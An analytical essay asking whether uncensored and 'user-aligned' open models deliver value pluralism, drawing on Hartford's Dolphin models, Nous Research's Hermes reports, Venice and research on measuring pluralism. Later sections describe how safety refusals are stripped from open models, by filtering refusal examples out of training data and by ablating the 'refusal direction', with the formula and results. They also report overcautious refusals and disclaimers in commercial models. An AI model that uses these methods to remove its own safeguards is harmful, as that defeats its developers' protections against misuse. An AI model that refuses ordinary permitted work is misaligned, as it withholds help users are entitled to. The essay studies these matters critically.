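# Do uncensored and user-aligned language models deliver value pluralism or a different default?

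## What do "uncensored", "user-aligned" and "value pluralism" mean?

An uncensored language model is an AI text generator that someone has altered or trained so that it rarely refuses requests. It is usually made from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and change it. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Bahrad Sokhansanj examined 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and described the uncensored ones as adapted to bypass safeguards.

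People who make uncensored models tend to argue that large companies build their own moral and political outlook into the models they release, and that removing the refusals and caveats returns the choice of values to the user. Critics answer that the underlying model already has values of some kind, and that answering everything is itself a position. Either side can appeal to pluralism, but the word has several meanings, and an uncensored model might deliver one kind of pluralism while doing nothing for another.

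### How a model comes to behave as it does

A developer first collects an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts well which word (strictly, which fragment of a word) comes next. The result is called a base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, but it isn't yet an assistant. Given a question, it may write four more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) give the example of one base model that can write news articles, 1990s web code and impassioned forum posts about fictional romances. They find this range fascinating but hard for an average user to control.

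*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering can remove up to 90% of the raw text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and that the filters reflect their makers' idea of quality.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually starts by assembling a large set of instructions, each with a good reply, and training the model to produce similar replies. From these examples the model learns tone and length, as well as when to refuse and in what words. *Uncensored Models*, an early defence of uncensored models by Eric Hartford, who makes them, gives a case from a training set for a model named WizardLM. The instruction asks for help with a spy's puzzle, hiding the words "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The example reply is a refusal, on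 the ground that the model cannot assist with espionage. Hartford adds that open developers typically got their example answers by querying ChatGPT, so the data reflected OpenAI's policies.

Leaving refusals out of the examples works by the same mechanism in the other direction. Teknium and colleagues did this for Hermes 3, a family of open models from the developer Nous Research. The examples still reflect their makers' judgement. For the successor, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, describe a second language model that grades candidate answers against a rubric somebody wrote, usually covering coherence, relevance, complexity, style and tone. They discard an answer that keeps failing.

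Many developers then train the model on people's preferences. People called annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, and then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles and an AI system grades the answers. All these methods raise the question of whose preferences count. Ziems and colleagues point out that project managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) add in *Position* that the usual method implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among people as noise.

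Some assistants are released without preference training. Nous Research tried it on Hermes 3, saw a moderate gain for the smallest version and almost none for the larger ones, and released the larger ones without it.

The last layer, the system prompt, involves no training. It is a block of standing instructions at the start of a conversation that tells the model how to read everything that follows. These instructions can be as trivial as talking like a pirate, or they can set out a political outlook. The Hermes 3 models try to adopt whatever world view the system prompt indicates, and with the largest version, an empty prompt does not necessarily produce the familiar helpful assistant. A model's default is what it does when nobody has told it which values to apply.

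"User-aligned" models are trained to follow the user, or the operator who writes the system prompt, over the developer's own moral rules. Nous Research calls this "neutrally aligned", which Teknium and colleagues use to mean that the training data strongly encourages the model to follow system and user instructions exactly, where commercial models may refuse on moral grounds. Hermes 4 has the same label, though Nous Research built it on two different model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. "Neutral" here describes how a model treats its instructions, which is a much weaker claim than neutrality on the questions themselves. It does not specify what the model will do when an instruction contains no values to follow.

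### Refusing, moralising and taking a stance

Hartford complains that ChatGPT is coy, refuses, or answers with bias. Talk of "censorship" tends to treat these as the same thing, but a model can easily do one without the others, for example on the question of when, if ever, the law should let a doctor help a patient die.

A model refuses if it declines to discuss a question, such as whether assisted dying should be legal. It moralises if it adds moral comments that nobody asked for, such as ending a summary of Dutch law with a reminder that all life is precious. Its stance is the position it takes on the question, for instance that terminally ill patients should have the option. One model might politely refuse without moralising, while another might answer without caveats and favour legalisation every time. Most users would see the second model as less censored, even though its opinion is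 fixed.

The three concepts are related. If a model will write a speech for legalisation but not one against it, its refusals amount to taking a side, and removing them lets opponents of legalisation get the same help as supporters. If the model refuses to write either speech, we can't infer from the removal of its refusals which side its answers will favour.

Refusals are also fairly easy to find in a training set because they use stock phrases, while biased answers are harder to identify. Hartford planned to filter out both, and a reader commenting under the post asked how one would recognise a biased answer, and whether the filter would just add the filterer's own bias in some other direction. Researchers can't answer that by counting refusals; they have to measure values directly. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), for example, scores how strongly an answer expresses a given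 value, and profiles refusals separately.

### Value pluralism among philosophers

In moral philosophy, value pluralism is the view that there really are several distinct values, which do not reduce to one another or to some supervalue (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Value Pluralism*, 2006). Monists hold that there is one ultimate value, such as happiness, and that things like friendship and liberty matter only as far as they contribute to it. Pluralism is not relativism, since a pluralist can think many value systems are mistaken.

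Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher most closely associated with value pluralism, thought that genuine values often conflict, such as liberty with equality, mercy with justice, and knowledge with happiness. He also thought they were incommensurable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he seems to have meant that there is no "common currency" for weighing any two of them in the abstract, and no general rule that always puts one first. Pluralism in this sense does not require two people to disagree, because a single doctor can feel the pull of both a patient's autonomy and the protection of life.

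Value pluralism fits awkwardly with the training methods described above, because a reward model gives each answer one number, which looks a lot like a common currency for values. Sorensen and colleagues concede a similar problem with their own proposals. They note that many value pluralists deny that values can be traded off at all, and that this view is incompatible with tests of a model's ability to make such trade-offs, and with most of machine learning.

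Political pluralism is a separate doctrine about how far a government may restrict people from living by their own values. A person can defend toleration without believing that there are many values that cannot be reduced to one. The case for uncensored models seems closer to political pluralism. Hartford denies that there is one correct alignment, but adds that even if there were, it should not have to be OpenAI's, which is an argument about who gets to choose.

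### Pluralism in a model

For language models, the standard definitions come from Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguish three ways in which a single model can be pluralistic.

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its reply to a question with several reasonable answers covers all of them. The name comes from the "Overton window", a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Some questions instead have a correct answer, which someone can verify conclusively or on which nearly everyone agrees. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population agree with it. Someone must decide which answers count as reasonable, either by polling people and setting a minimum level of support or by imposing a rule, and Sorensen and colleagues explicitly allow extra restrictions for safety.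 If the boundary is drawn badly, the model produces false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one.

A model shows steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a chosen perspective, such as a school of thought, a culture or a particular value. Formally, the developer specifies a set of attributes, and for any attribute *a* in the set, the model's answer must be consistent with *a* or follow from it. Again, somebody has to decide what goes in the set, and hate speech is the obvious hard case. A model told to answer as a Muslim or as a conservative may also reduce a varied group to its best-known opinion. Kim and colleagues extend the definition to cover how strongly the answer reflects each value. A user could ask for a little weight on tradition and a lot on fairness, and the answer would have to show both at roughly those levels.

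Distributional pluralism is about many replies together. For a given question, the model must be as likely to give each answer as the members of a named population are. This suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is less obviously what anyone wants from an adviser, because a common opinion will come out often even if it is harmful. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask, without answering, who that would be for a general product like ChatGPT. (Their own early tests suggest that ordinary post-training moves models away from human distributions.)

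They doubt that one model can satisfy all three definitions, since covering every reasonable view may conflict with matching how common each view is. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works in and around the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) add that calling a model pluralistic means little without stating whose views it is measured against, whether those of a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Only 29 of the 70 works met their criteria for stating both the kind of pluralism and an empirically grounded human reference.

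Hartford's defence points to a further kind of pluralism, pluralism across models. Hartford writes that Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and every other demographic and interest group each deserve their own model. On this view, no single model needs to be even-handed, because the variety is in the range of models people can choose from, much as a newsstand can be varied while each paper is partisan.

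### Five models and a divided public

Suppose pollsters ask a population when the law should let a doctor help a patient die, and 60% answer "only in terminal illness", 30% "never", and 10% "whenever a competent adult asks". Suppose we then ask five models the same question.

The usual measure of the gap between a model's answers and the public's is the total variation distance. For each possible answer, take the difference between the model's share and the public's share, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the sum:

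TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The distance is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the public's distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model that always gives the majority answer has the distribution (1, 0, 0), so its distance is ½(0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4. A model that samples its answers at the public's rates has a distance of 0.

| Model | Reply when nobody gives it a viewpoint | Distance from the public | Views in one reply |
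|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | none | no answers to compare | 0 of 3 |
| Always gives the majority answer | "only in terminal illness" | 0.4 | 1 of 3 |
| Samples 60/30/10 | one answer, drawn at the public's rates | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Lists all three views | all three | does not apply | 3 of 3 |
| Answers as told | whatever its default is | depends on its default | depends on its default |

If removing the first model's refusals turns it into the second model, the user gains an answer, which may be worth a good deal. But all users get the same opinion, and the 40% of the public who disagree with the majority will still never see their view unless they ask for it. If we count a refusal as a fourth possible answer, which nobody in the public gave, the edit lowers the model's distance on the distributional measure from 1 to 0.4. However, giving any of the three opinions every time would also lower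 it. Always answering "never" gives 0.7, and always answering "whenever a competent adult asks" gives 0.9. A model that picked among the three at random, with no information about the public, would get 0.27, which is much better than the majority model's 0.4.

The sampling model gets a perfect score because it matches the public exactly, but someone who asks it once gets only one view and can't tell that other people get different ones. Only the listing model shows a user in a single reply that people disagree. Unless it also reports how many people hold each view, a reader might think the three views are equally popular.

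Small distances can mislead too. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani that applies directly here, a model that answered 60/40/0 would have a distance of only 0.1 but would leave out a view that one person in ten holds. They also show that a model can match a population perfectly while reversing the views of the groups within it. If two groups are the same size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favour of something, a model that swaps them still produces a 50/50 split overall. Its distance is 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

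The fifth model is the user-aligned one, and it can be the same model as the second. By default, it gives the majority answer every time. When told to answer as a member of a particular religious community, it always answers "never". Whether that is faithful to the community depends on what its members think. Suppose they split 20/70/10 over the three answers, with 70% choosing "never". The default model's distance from them is 0.8, and the steered model's is 0.3. By the comparison Wu and Bodhwani recommend, steering has moved the model much closer to the community. But a model can follow instructions closely and still represent a group poorly, as this one does by leaving out the three in ten members who answer differently.

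### What each kind would require of an uncensored model

To satisfy Overton pluralism, an uncensored model would have to describe the range of reasonable views on a contested question without being asked to. It would need to be willing to answer, but the edit that removes its refusals would also have to leave it inclined to describe several positions rather than pick one. Its maker would still have to judge which views are reasonable, which conflicts with the aim of no longer making such judgements for other people.

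Steerable pluralism is closest to what the makers of user-aligned models promise. To achieve it, a model would have to adopt values its developer dislikes as readily as those its developer shares, and represent them in a way that matches independent evidence from people who hold them. It would also have to do this consistently on questions the system prompt never mentions.

Distributional pluralism requires a model's answers, sampled many times, to match the spread of views in a named population, including minority views. Following instructions can't achieve this by itself. Removing refusals would help only if the underlying model already had that spread of answers, or if someone trained it to.

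Pluralism across models requires models that differ in stance, that people can find and run, and that together represent the views of more of the public than the big companies' models do. No individual model has to represent more than one view. A hundred uncensored models that all give the answer "only in terminal illness" would count as one model for this purpose.

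## Why would removing a developer's values give users more choice?

Hartford gave four reasons for uncensored models in 2023, only two of which concern the variety of values. He uses "alignment" to mean the values and limits that post-training gives a model, and he thought OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for general purposes. He believed a popular public chatbot should resist questions about building bombs or cooking methamphetamine, and that such limits also protect the company from legal and political trouble. But he wanted other models to exist as well, for people who run one on their own computer or want to build on top of it.

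### Hartford's four arguments

Hartford's argument about culture starts from his impression that ChatGPT's answers followed American popular culture and American law, with a liberal and progressive slant, though he could not see how OpenAI had trained it. Open models that learned from ChatGPT's answers picked up the same slant. Other countries have other cultures, and every country has factions. Hartford's call for a model for every group doesn't depend on OpenAI's values being bad, because even if every available model had the same good values, people with other values would have no model that shared theirs.

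Hartford also argues that refusals block legitimate uses. A novelist may need characters who murder and torture, as in *Game of Thrones*. Erotic role-play is legal, whatever one thinks of it, and wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. These are mostly complaints that refusals are based on a request's topic rather than its purpose. They don't depend on a disagreement about values, since the novelist and OpenAI presumably both think murder is wrong.

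Hartford also argues from ownership. His toaster toasts when he wants it to, his knife cuts what he wants, and he sees no reason why a model on his own computer should decide when to answer him. The analogy works well for refusals, because a toaster that didn't toast on demand would be defective. It works less well for stance, which toasters don't have. A model's answer to a question about assisted dying will usually lean some way, and the model's owner may not have chosen which.

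The last argument is about what Hartford calls composable alignment, where people add the values they want to a model as a separate layer. He thinks they must start from a model that follows instructions but has no alignment of its own. The best reason for this is that users can add limits to a model but may not be able to remove the ones it came with. Suppose a religious school and a crime novelist both start with a model that refuses nothing. The school can tell it to avoid certain topics, and the novelist can use it as it is. If they start with a model that refuses to discuss violence, it still suits the school, but the novelist can't use it for violent scenes. Starting without limits seems to leave everyone at least as many options as starting with them.

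However, an instruction to avoid a topic may hold less firmly than training does, and the school might care about the difference. Hartford overstates the point when he says that without an unaligned start there is nothing to build on, because further training can overwrite old values as well as add new ones. How well it does so has to be measured. His own starting point was not clearly unaligned, since ChatGPT had written many of the answers that remained after his filtering.

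Hartford's later models are called Dolphin. Their standard model card (the page that describes a model to people downloading it) presents much the same case to businesses. According to the card, closed providers control the alignment, use the same one for every application, and can see every query. With Dolphin, "You decide the alignment." The "you" is the system owner, who writes the system prompt. If a company builds a customer service bot on Dolphin, the company decides the alignment for its customers.

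### Nous Research and "aligned to you"

In Nous Research's Hermes 3 report, Teknium and colleagues argue that guardrails belong in the system around a language model rather than in the model itself, because the model has very little direct agency. It produces text, and the people who build an application around it determine whether that text can send an email or move money. Teknium and colleagues say that for Hermes "there is no such thing as latent thoughtcrime," and that putting guardrails in the model amounts to a "lobotomization" of possible lines of thinking before anyone has tried to use them.

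This is a reasonable engineering argument. A tutoring service for children and a writing tool for crime novelists need different limits, and one model can serve both if each operator sets its own. It also fits Hartford's concession, since the operator of a public chatbot can add the restrictions it needs. Nous did something like this when it launched its own chatbot. When a VentureBeat reporter asked about the chatbot's warnings on sensitive topics, Shivani Mitra of Nous replied that the company had not modified the model but had used the system prompt to add "common sense warnings rather than hard-stop rails". An operator who wanted a hard stop would need something more, such as a separate filter.

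In its launch post for Hermes 3, Nous Research complains that closed models "hallucinate an authority's form of morality" and that no amount of prompting can fit them to an individual. It calls its own aim "individual-alignment". Hartford mostly had groups in mind, but Nous promises steerable pluralism, with one model that can fit each person.

By 2025 Nous Research was marketing its models with this promise. It announced Hermes 4 as the latest of its "user-aligned models", and the model card, *Hermes-4-14B*, describes it as "aligned to you". Nous says there that it wants models that can produce the full range of human expression and that people can align to their own values. As evidence, it cites a high score on RefusalBench, its own test of how rarely a model refuses, and it equates a high score with "conforming to your values". Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* also equates the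 two for a later version.

A downloaded model can't literally be "aligned to you", because everyone who downloads Hermes 4 14B gets the same parameters and Nous knows nothing about most of these users. The model can only be fitted to a particular person afterwards, through a system prompt or more training. A low refusal rate helps with this because the model is less likely to reject the instructions, but the rate doesn't measure what the model will do with them.

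According to TWiT's summary of an interview, Nous's chief executive, Jeffrey Quesnelle, uses "neutrally aligned" to mean that users can tune and control the model themselves, instead of having opaque corporate or political policies govern it.

Nous Research's *Open Source AI Ethics* is mainly about power. Nous asks readers on the left how they would feel about Donald Trump controlling the licensing of AI, and readers on the right how they would feel about Kamala Harris determining what counts as truth, bias and misinformation. Governments change, so people who like today's controller may well dislike the next one. Nous would rather nobody had that control. It adds that closed models leak anyway, and that outsiders can inspect an open model for faults. None of this requires people's models to differ in values. Someone who believed in only one correct morality could accept the whole argument,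 out of fear that the wrong people might end up in charge of AI.

The same text contains the sentence "Tools are neutral" and gives the example of a hammer, which can build a house or kill someone. The example concerns neutrality about how a tool is used, which is separate from whether a model's answers lean one way on abortion or taxation.

In 2026 Nous Research mainly promotes Hermes Agent, software that lets a language model use tools, keep notes and carry out tasks. Nous publishes it under the MIT licence, which lets people run and modify their own copy. The agent is supposed to build "a deepening model of who you are across sessions". This could help the user-aligned approach, because few people want to write down their moral outlook before asking a question. However, an agent could learn how someone likes their spreadsheets formatted without learning anything about their politics, and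 Nous doesn't claim on its home page that the agent picks up moral or political values.

The agent also makes part of the 2024 argument seem outdated. A model inside such a harness acts in the world, so it is harder to claim that its dispositions hardly matter until somebody builds a system around it. But an operator who owns the harness can decide which tools the model may use, and that is the system-level control that Teknium and colleagues recommended.

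### Venice and Prime Intellect

Erik Voorhees, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, launched the consumer chatbot service Venice.ai in 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the service was built on Nous's open-source AI, that the company said it did not store questions, and that Voorhees compared separating AI from the state to separating church and state. The comparison is useful because separating church and state stops a government from imposing a religion, which would be worth doing even in a country where everyone freely belonged to the same church.

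On its site, Venice stresses users' "sovereignty", privacy, and freedom to create. It objects that big companies' restrictions and "ideological biases" make AI less accurate, and that their models patronise people by suggesting they shouldn't ask certain questions. These are claims about quality and respect, and Venice doesn't say there that its users will end up with more varied values or that its models express more varied ones.

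Venice says in its help pages that the platform "remains neutral", that each model's publisher has trained it with its own rules and boundaries, and that users can choose the models they are most comfortable with. This is a modest form of pluralism across models, and a more careful claim than some others from the company. In the talk *The Future of AI*, Venice's chief operating officer, Baker-Taylor (2024), called open, uncensored and decentralised AI "impervious to political fancy and ideology". That can't be true of the models if publishers train their own rules into them, though it might be true of the platform.

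How much the menu matters depends on how many people use it. According to *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?*, a copy of the model card from the hosting company FriendliAI, one of Hartford's Dolphin models became "Venice Uncensored", the default for all Venice users, so anyone who never opened the menu would have got that model. Voorhees has also predicted more personal AI. He told Chris (2025) in an interview that AI agents will operate "according to our preferences and values", but did not explain there how the agents would learn what those are.

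Prime Intellect builds infrastructure for training open models. In its founding announcement, Prime Intellect (2024) said that power over AI should not rest with a few, and proposed that people who contribute computing power, code or money should jointly own the resulting models. Voorhees and Shivani of Nous Research were among its early investors, so these companies are not entirely independent of each other. The announcement mentions values only once, in a plan to explore decentralised governance that would align AI progress with "collective human values". This could mean a process that allows for many outlooks, but it could equally mean voting on one set of values for everybody. Prime Intellect did not say which, and it did not claim that users' values would become more varied.

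By 2026, when Prime Intellect published *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, ownership had come to mean something more commercial. Companies can now own the process of training a model on their own product and so build a "compounding moat" against competitors. The main example is Ramp, which trained a model to find answers in spreadsheets. The model beat Anthropic's Opus at this task and ran 27% faster than the smaller Haiku. Prime Intellect reported over 6,000 customers and more than $100 million in annualised revenue. The announcement did not discuss values, censorship or pluralism. Its case for ownership did not depend on them, since a company can have an excellent reason to own a spreadsheet model without caring how the model answers moral questions.

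### Four reasons that can come apart

These texts mix at least four reasons for removing a developer's values: people should control the software they run (ownership), companies should not decide what adults may read or ask (anti-paternalism), models that refuse less do more of the work people want (usefulness), and people with different values should have models that reflect those values (pluralism). Someone can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others.

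Ownership doesn't guarantee pluralism, since a million people could each run their own copy of the same model and get the same opinion from every copy. A single company could also offer pluralism without ownership by hosting a hundred models with very different outlooks on its own servers. Venice is partly like this, because its users can choose among several models that run on other people's computers.

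An ordinary developer can also make a model more useful. OpenAI could loosen its rules for fiction, which would satisfy the novelist but leave OpenAI in charge of the rules. In a thread quoted by VentureBeat, Nous investor Tommy Shaughnessy complained that disclaimers and excess caution are "annoying as hell" and hurt usability. A user who shares all of the developer's values could reasonably make the same complaint.

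Pluralism and anti-paternalism may conflict. Some of the religious groups that Hartford has in mind would presumably want a model that refuses more than ChatGPT does, and parents might want one that declines to discuss sex with their children. An uncensored model is at best a starting point for building these. Nor does pluralism require a model to answer everything. Nous accuses parts of the industry of deliberately confusing catastrophic risks with the question of whether a model can say controversial things. If we separate the two, as Nous asks, a model could decline to help with bioweapons and still represent every party and religion in the country. The case for variety of values supports removing limits on contested opinions, but it gives little reason to remove limits on recipes for methamphetamine.

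### The pluralism argument, premise by premise

None of these sources contains the full pluralism argument, so the version below combines Hartford's points about culture and composability with Nous's account of instructions.

1. The developers of the leading models build their own values into them during post-training.
2. Other people can remove those values.
3. What remains is neutral, or at least open to whatever values someone gives it.
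4. Users then add their own values.
5. Therefore, the values that models express become more varied across users.

The best evidence for premise 1 would be the developers' own rules and a comparison of how a base model and the assistant made from it answer the same questions. Hartford had only his impressions of ChatGPT. In the Hermes 4 paper, Teknium and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers about being an AI or visibly reworded their answers to fit safety rules, even when the prompts were plainly fictional. They call this "policy rigidity". It supports the complaint about moralising and caution, but it is much weaker evidence about which side the models take. It also matters whether all developers build in the same values. If American and Chinese companies differ a lot, users already have some choice without anyone removing a developer's values.

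To test premise 2, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after uncensoring, measuring refusals, moralising and stance separately. A fall in refusals alone would not show whose values the answers reflect.

The two versions of premise 3 require different tests. To check for neutrality, researchers could sample a model's answers many times without a system prompt and see whether they favour one side. Nous Research reports that when its staff left Hermes 3's system prompt blank and asked "Who are you?", the largest version role-played a frightened amnesiac who didn't know where it was. Smaller versions do this too, though less often. This character is less fixed than the usual helpful assistant, but a model without a fixed character may still have a predictable opinion about assisted dying.

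Nous also trained Hermes 3 primarily on answers written by language models, and prioritized conversations from the strongest models. Training on these answers could have given Hermes 3 those models' values, which is a good reason to test its neutrality rather than assume it.

Openness is a weaker condition and probably matters more to Nous. A model can lean one way by default and still be open, as long as it meets the requirements of steerable pluralism. A model that wrote a good progressive essay but a caricature of a conservative one would fail, even though it refused neither request.

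Premise 4 makes one claim about what users can do and another about what they actually do. Teknium and colleagues report encouraging evidence for the first claim. When they told models to stop flattering the user, most changed only their politeness, while Hermes 4 also changed its reasoning. However, this evidence comes from the model's developers and concerns conversational style more than moral values. To test the second claim, we would need records of what users write in their system prompts, because some customisations, such as a pirate voice or a preferred coding style, don't give the model any values.

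The share of users who do add values makes a large difference to the conclusion. Take the earlier example, where 60%, 30% and 10% of the public hold three different views on assisted dying, and suppose an uncensored model gives the majority view by default. Let *s* be the share of users who give it their own view. Assume generously that these users are a perfect cross-section of the public and that the model follows them perfectly. The answers people receive, taken together, then have this distance from the public's views:

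TV = 0.4 × (1 − *s*)

The distance is 0.4 if nobody adds anything, 0.38 if one user in twenty does, and 0.2 if half do. When *s* is small, the default determines most of what people read, and the conclusion follows only if the strong, neutral version of premise 3 holds.

Removing a developer's values gives users more choice only where they couldn't get the same result by instructing an ordinary model. If ChatGPT will already answer a question as a devout Catholic when told to, an uncensored model adds little for devout Catholics on that question. It would add most for people whose views the big companies' models refuse to express or express badly, so comparisons between uncensored and ordinary models should focus on those views.

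Even if every user gave the model their own values and it followed them faithfully, the answers would be pluralistic only in that they varied as much as the users do. Each person would mostly get their own opinion back and would still have to ask to learn what the other side thinks.

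## What does removing refusals change, and what does it leave in place?

There are two main ways to remove refusals from an open model. One is to retrain it on example answers, leaving out any that refuse or moralise. The other is to edit the finished model to remove its internal signal for refusing. Neither method directly targets the model's opinions, but they may still change as a side effect, and how much they change seems to depend heavily on the model.

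### Filtering the training answers

Hartford's 2023 filtering of the WizardLM data is unusually easy to check because both versions of the dataset are public. According to the model card for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, the aim was to remove answers containing "alignment / moralizing". The original file had 70,000 instructions with answers, and the filtered one had 54,974.

In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (May 2023), the programmer Simon Willison looked at the 15,026 missing examples, a little over a fifth of the total. Hartford's script had deleted any answer containing a string from a long list, which included "respectful" and "morally". Some of the deletions seemed accidental. One instruction asked for the most frequent digit in a text but didn't include the text, so ChatGPT had apologised and asked for it. The script deleted this answer because it contained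 "I'm sorry,".

Matching strings is a poor way to find opinions. This filter would have deleted a template for a respectful letter to a landlord, or a summary of Kant's view that lying is morally wrong, but kept a confident essay in favour of rent control. It may also have deleted some of the more pluralistic answers, such as one that set out several views on abortion and then called for respectful debate. Willison didn't sort the missing rows by subject, so it isn't clear how often this happened.

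ChatGPT also wrote the answers that remain after refusals are filtered out. A model trained on them can pick up ChatGPT's tone, its choice of examples, and its habit of defending some claims while treating others as obvious. Suppose 1,000 of the original answers concern taxation, and that ChatGPT refused in 200 of them, favoured higher taxes in 600 and favoured lower taxes in 200. Removing only the refusals would leave 800 answers, of which 600 favour higher taxes. Among the answers that take a side, the split is 75 to 25 before and after filtering, but the share of all training answers on taxation that favour higher taxes rises from 60% to 75%.

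Developers still have this problem. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, an open-weight model that the American company NVIDIA released in 2026, was trained partly on text from other companies' models, including some by Chinese developers. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, quotes NVIDIA's acknowledgement that some of these models' outputs "implicitly align with specific political entities". NVIDIA used keyword filters to remove such material when it trained Bolt's parent model, but did not say whether the filters covered Chinese-language text. When Ko asked Bolt in English whether it supported Taiwan independence, one of the three answers gave the One China principle as the model's own position. Ko does not attribute this answer to the other companies' models, because the view could equally have come from web text or from the parent model.

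Keyword lists can misjudge stance even when they are written for a single political question. Ko applied two existing lists, designed to catch Beijing's position on Taiwan, to the answers in the study. They flagged 89 of the original Bolt's answers, but 64 of those never asserted Beijing's position. Most of the 64 reported it as Beijing's claim or denied it. A developer who used these lists to clean a training set would discard many answers that explain what each side thinks.

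Retraining on different answers can still make a model better at predicting people's opinions. Sinacola, Pachot and Petit (2025), in *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias*, tested Hartford's Dolphin models against the Llama and Mistral models they derive from. They gave each model the age, religion, country and other details of real World Values Survey respondents, and asked it to predict how each person had answered 30 yes/no opinion questions. Dolphin Llama 3 8B was about five percentage points more accurate on average than Meta's version, with somewhat larger gains for some of the groups whose answers Meta's version had predicted least accurately. Accuracy rose from 53% to 59% for Buddhists and from 52% to 59.4% for people in Southeast Asia. With Llama 3.1, the average gain was almost two points.

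This is evidence for steerable pluralism, because a model that predicts Buddhists' answers better can presumably also answer better on a Buddhist's behalf. But Dolphin Mistral got 53% and the ordinary Mistral got 63%, which doesn't fit well with Sinacola and colleagues' conclusion that uncensored models consistently did better. Hartford trained the Dolphin models on new data and also left out refusals, so either change could explain a difference in either direction. None of these small models was very good at the task, since a standard statistical method that had seen only 1% of the survey data got 71.6%.

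### Removing the refusal direction

Editing a finished model avoids this confusion because it adds no new training data. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). As a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to recognisable features of the text. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which gave them a direction that largely controlled refusal in the chat models they studied. When they removed this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing, and when they added it, the models refused harmless requests.

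Removing a direction means subtracting from the activation *x* whatever part of it lies along the refusal direction *r*, where *r* has length 1:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

The dot product x · r measures how much of the refusal signal is present. Real activations are far too long to write out, so suppose the activation x has only two numbers, (3, 2), and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). The dot product is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, so the edit subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 2), which contains no refusal signal for the model to act on.

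Suppose a later part of the model computes its stance on some question as the dot product of the activation with a stance direction *s*. If *s* is (0, 1), the result is 2 both before and after the edit, so any slant in the stance is unchanged. If *s* is (0.6, 0.8), the result falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, a drop of more than half, even though nobody intended to change this stance.

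In general, the edit changes the stance reading by

−(x · r)(s · r)

so the change depends on how strongly the prompt triggers the refusal signal and on how far the stance direction overlaps with the refusal direction. It can go either way. An especially innocent prompt might have a negative amount of refusal signal, for instance an activation of (−1, 2). The edit turns this into (0, 2) as well, and the reading along (0.6, 0.8) goes up, from 1.0 to 1.6. None of this depends on whether the stance is fair, popular or correct. The editor has estimated *r* from harmful and harmless requests, and has no information about the model's politics.

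In a real model, the altered activation passes through many more layers, so the size of the side effects has to be measured experimentally. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied how refusal relates to moral judgement in four open models. The most detailed results are for OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes copies of it from different stages of training. OLMo's internal representation of moral content formed during its training on raw text, and post-training changed it only by rotating it once. The refusal direction was mostly new in post-training and bore little resemblance to anything in the base model.

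The refusal direction in OLMo also barely overlapped with the moral representation, with only a tenth of its length inside it. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activation between matched pairs of requests and found that about three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral representation. OLMo seems to refuse when it detects a fairly narrow cue of harm, without drawing on most of what it has learned about right and wrong.

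OLMo's moral judgement is close to the (0, 1) case in the toy example, so removing refusals should leave it roughly unchanged. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose a moral verdict. After the edit, OLMo's accuracy rose from 75% to 79%, a difference of two scenarios. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, a difference of three scenarios, which was no more than random edits of the same size could produce.

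Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 75% to 60.4%, a loss of seven scenarios out of 48, while random edits of the same size left it at about 74.7%. This is probably because Llama's refusals draw on a broad range of moral content, so removing its estimated refusal direction also removes some of that content and damages the model's judgement. The edit eliminated refusals of harmful requests in OLMo and Qwen but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in Llama. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, no single direction removed more than about 4% of refusals without making the model incoherent.

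These scenarios have correct answers, so a lower score means that Llama got worse at matching them. We can't tell from the score whether Llama moved towards rival values or just became more erratic. Most contested political questions have no answer key, and a model could keep a perfect score here while strongly favoring one side on all of them.

Another result bears on Hartford's idea that people can start with an unrestricted model and add their own limits. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much four personas affected the models' compliance with borderline requests. After the edit, OLMo complied with everything, and the differences between personas nearly vanished. This might be a problem for an operator who wants a strict persona, but it is only a hint because the personas weren't written to impose limits.

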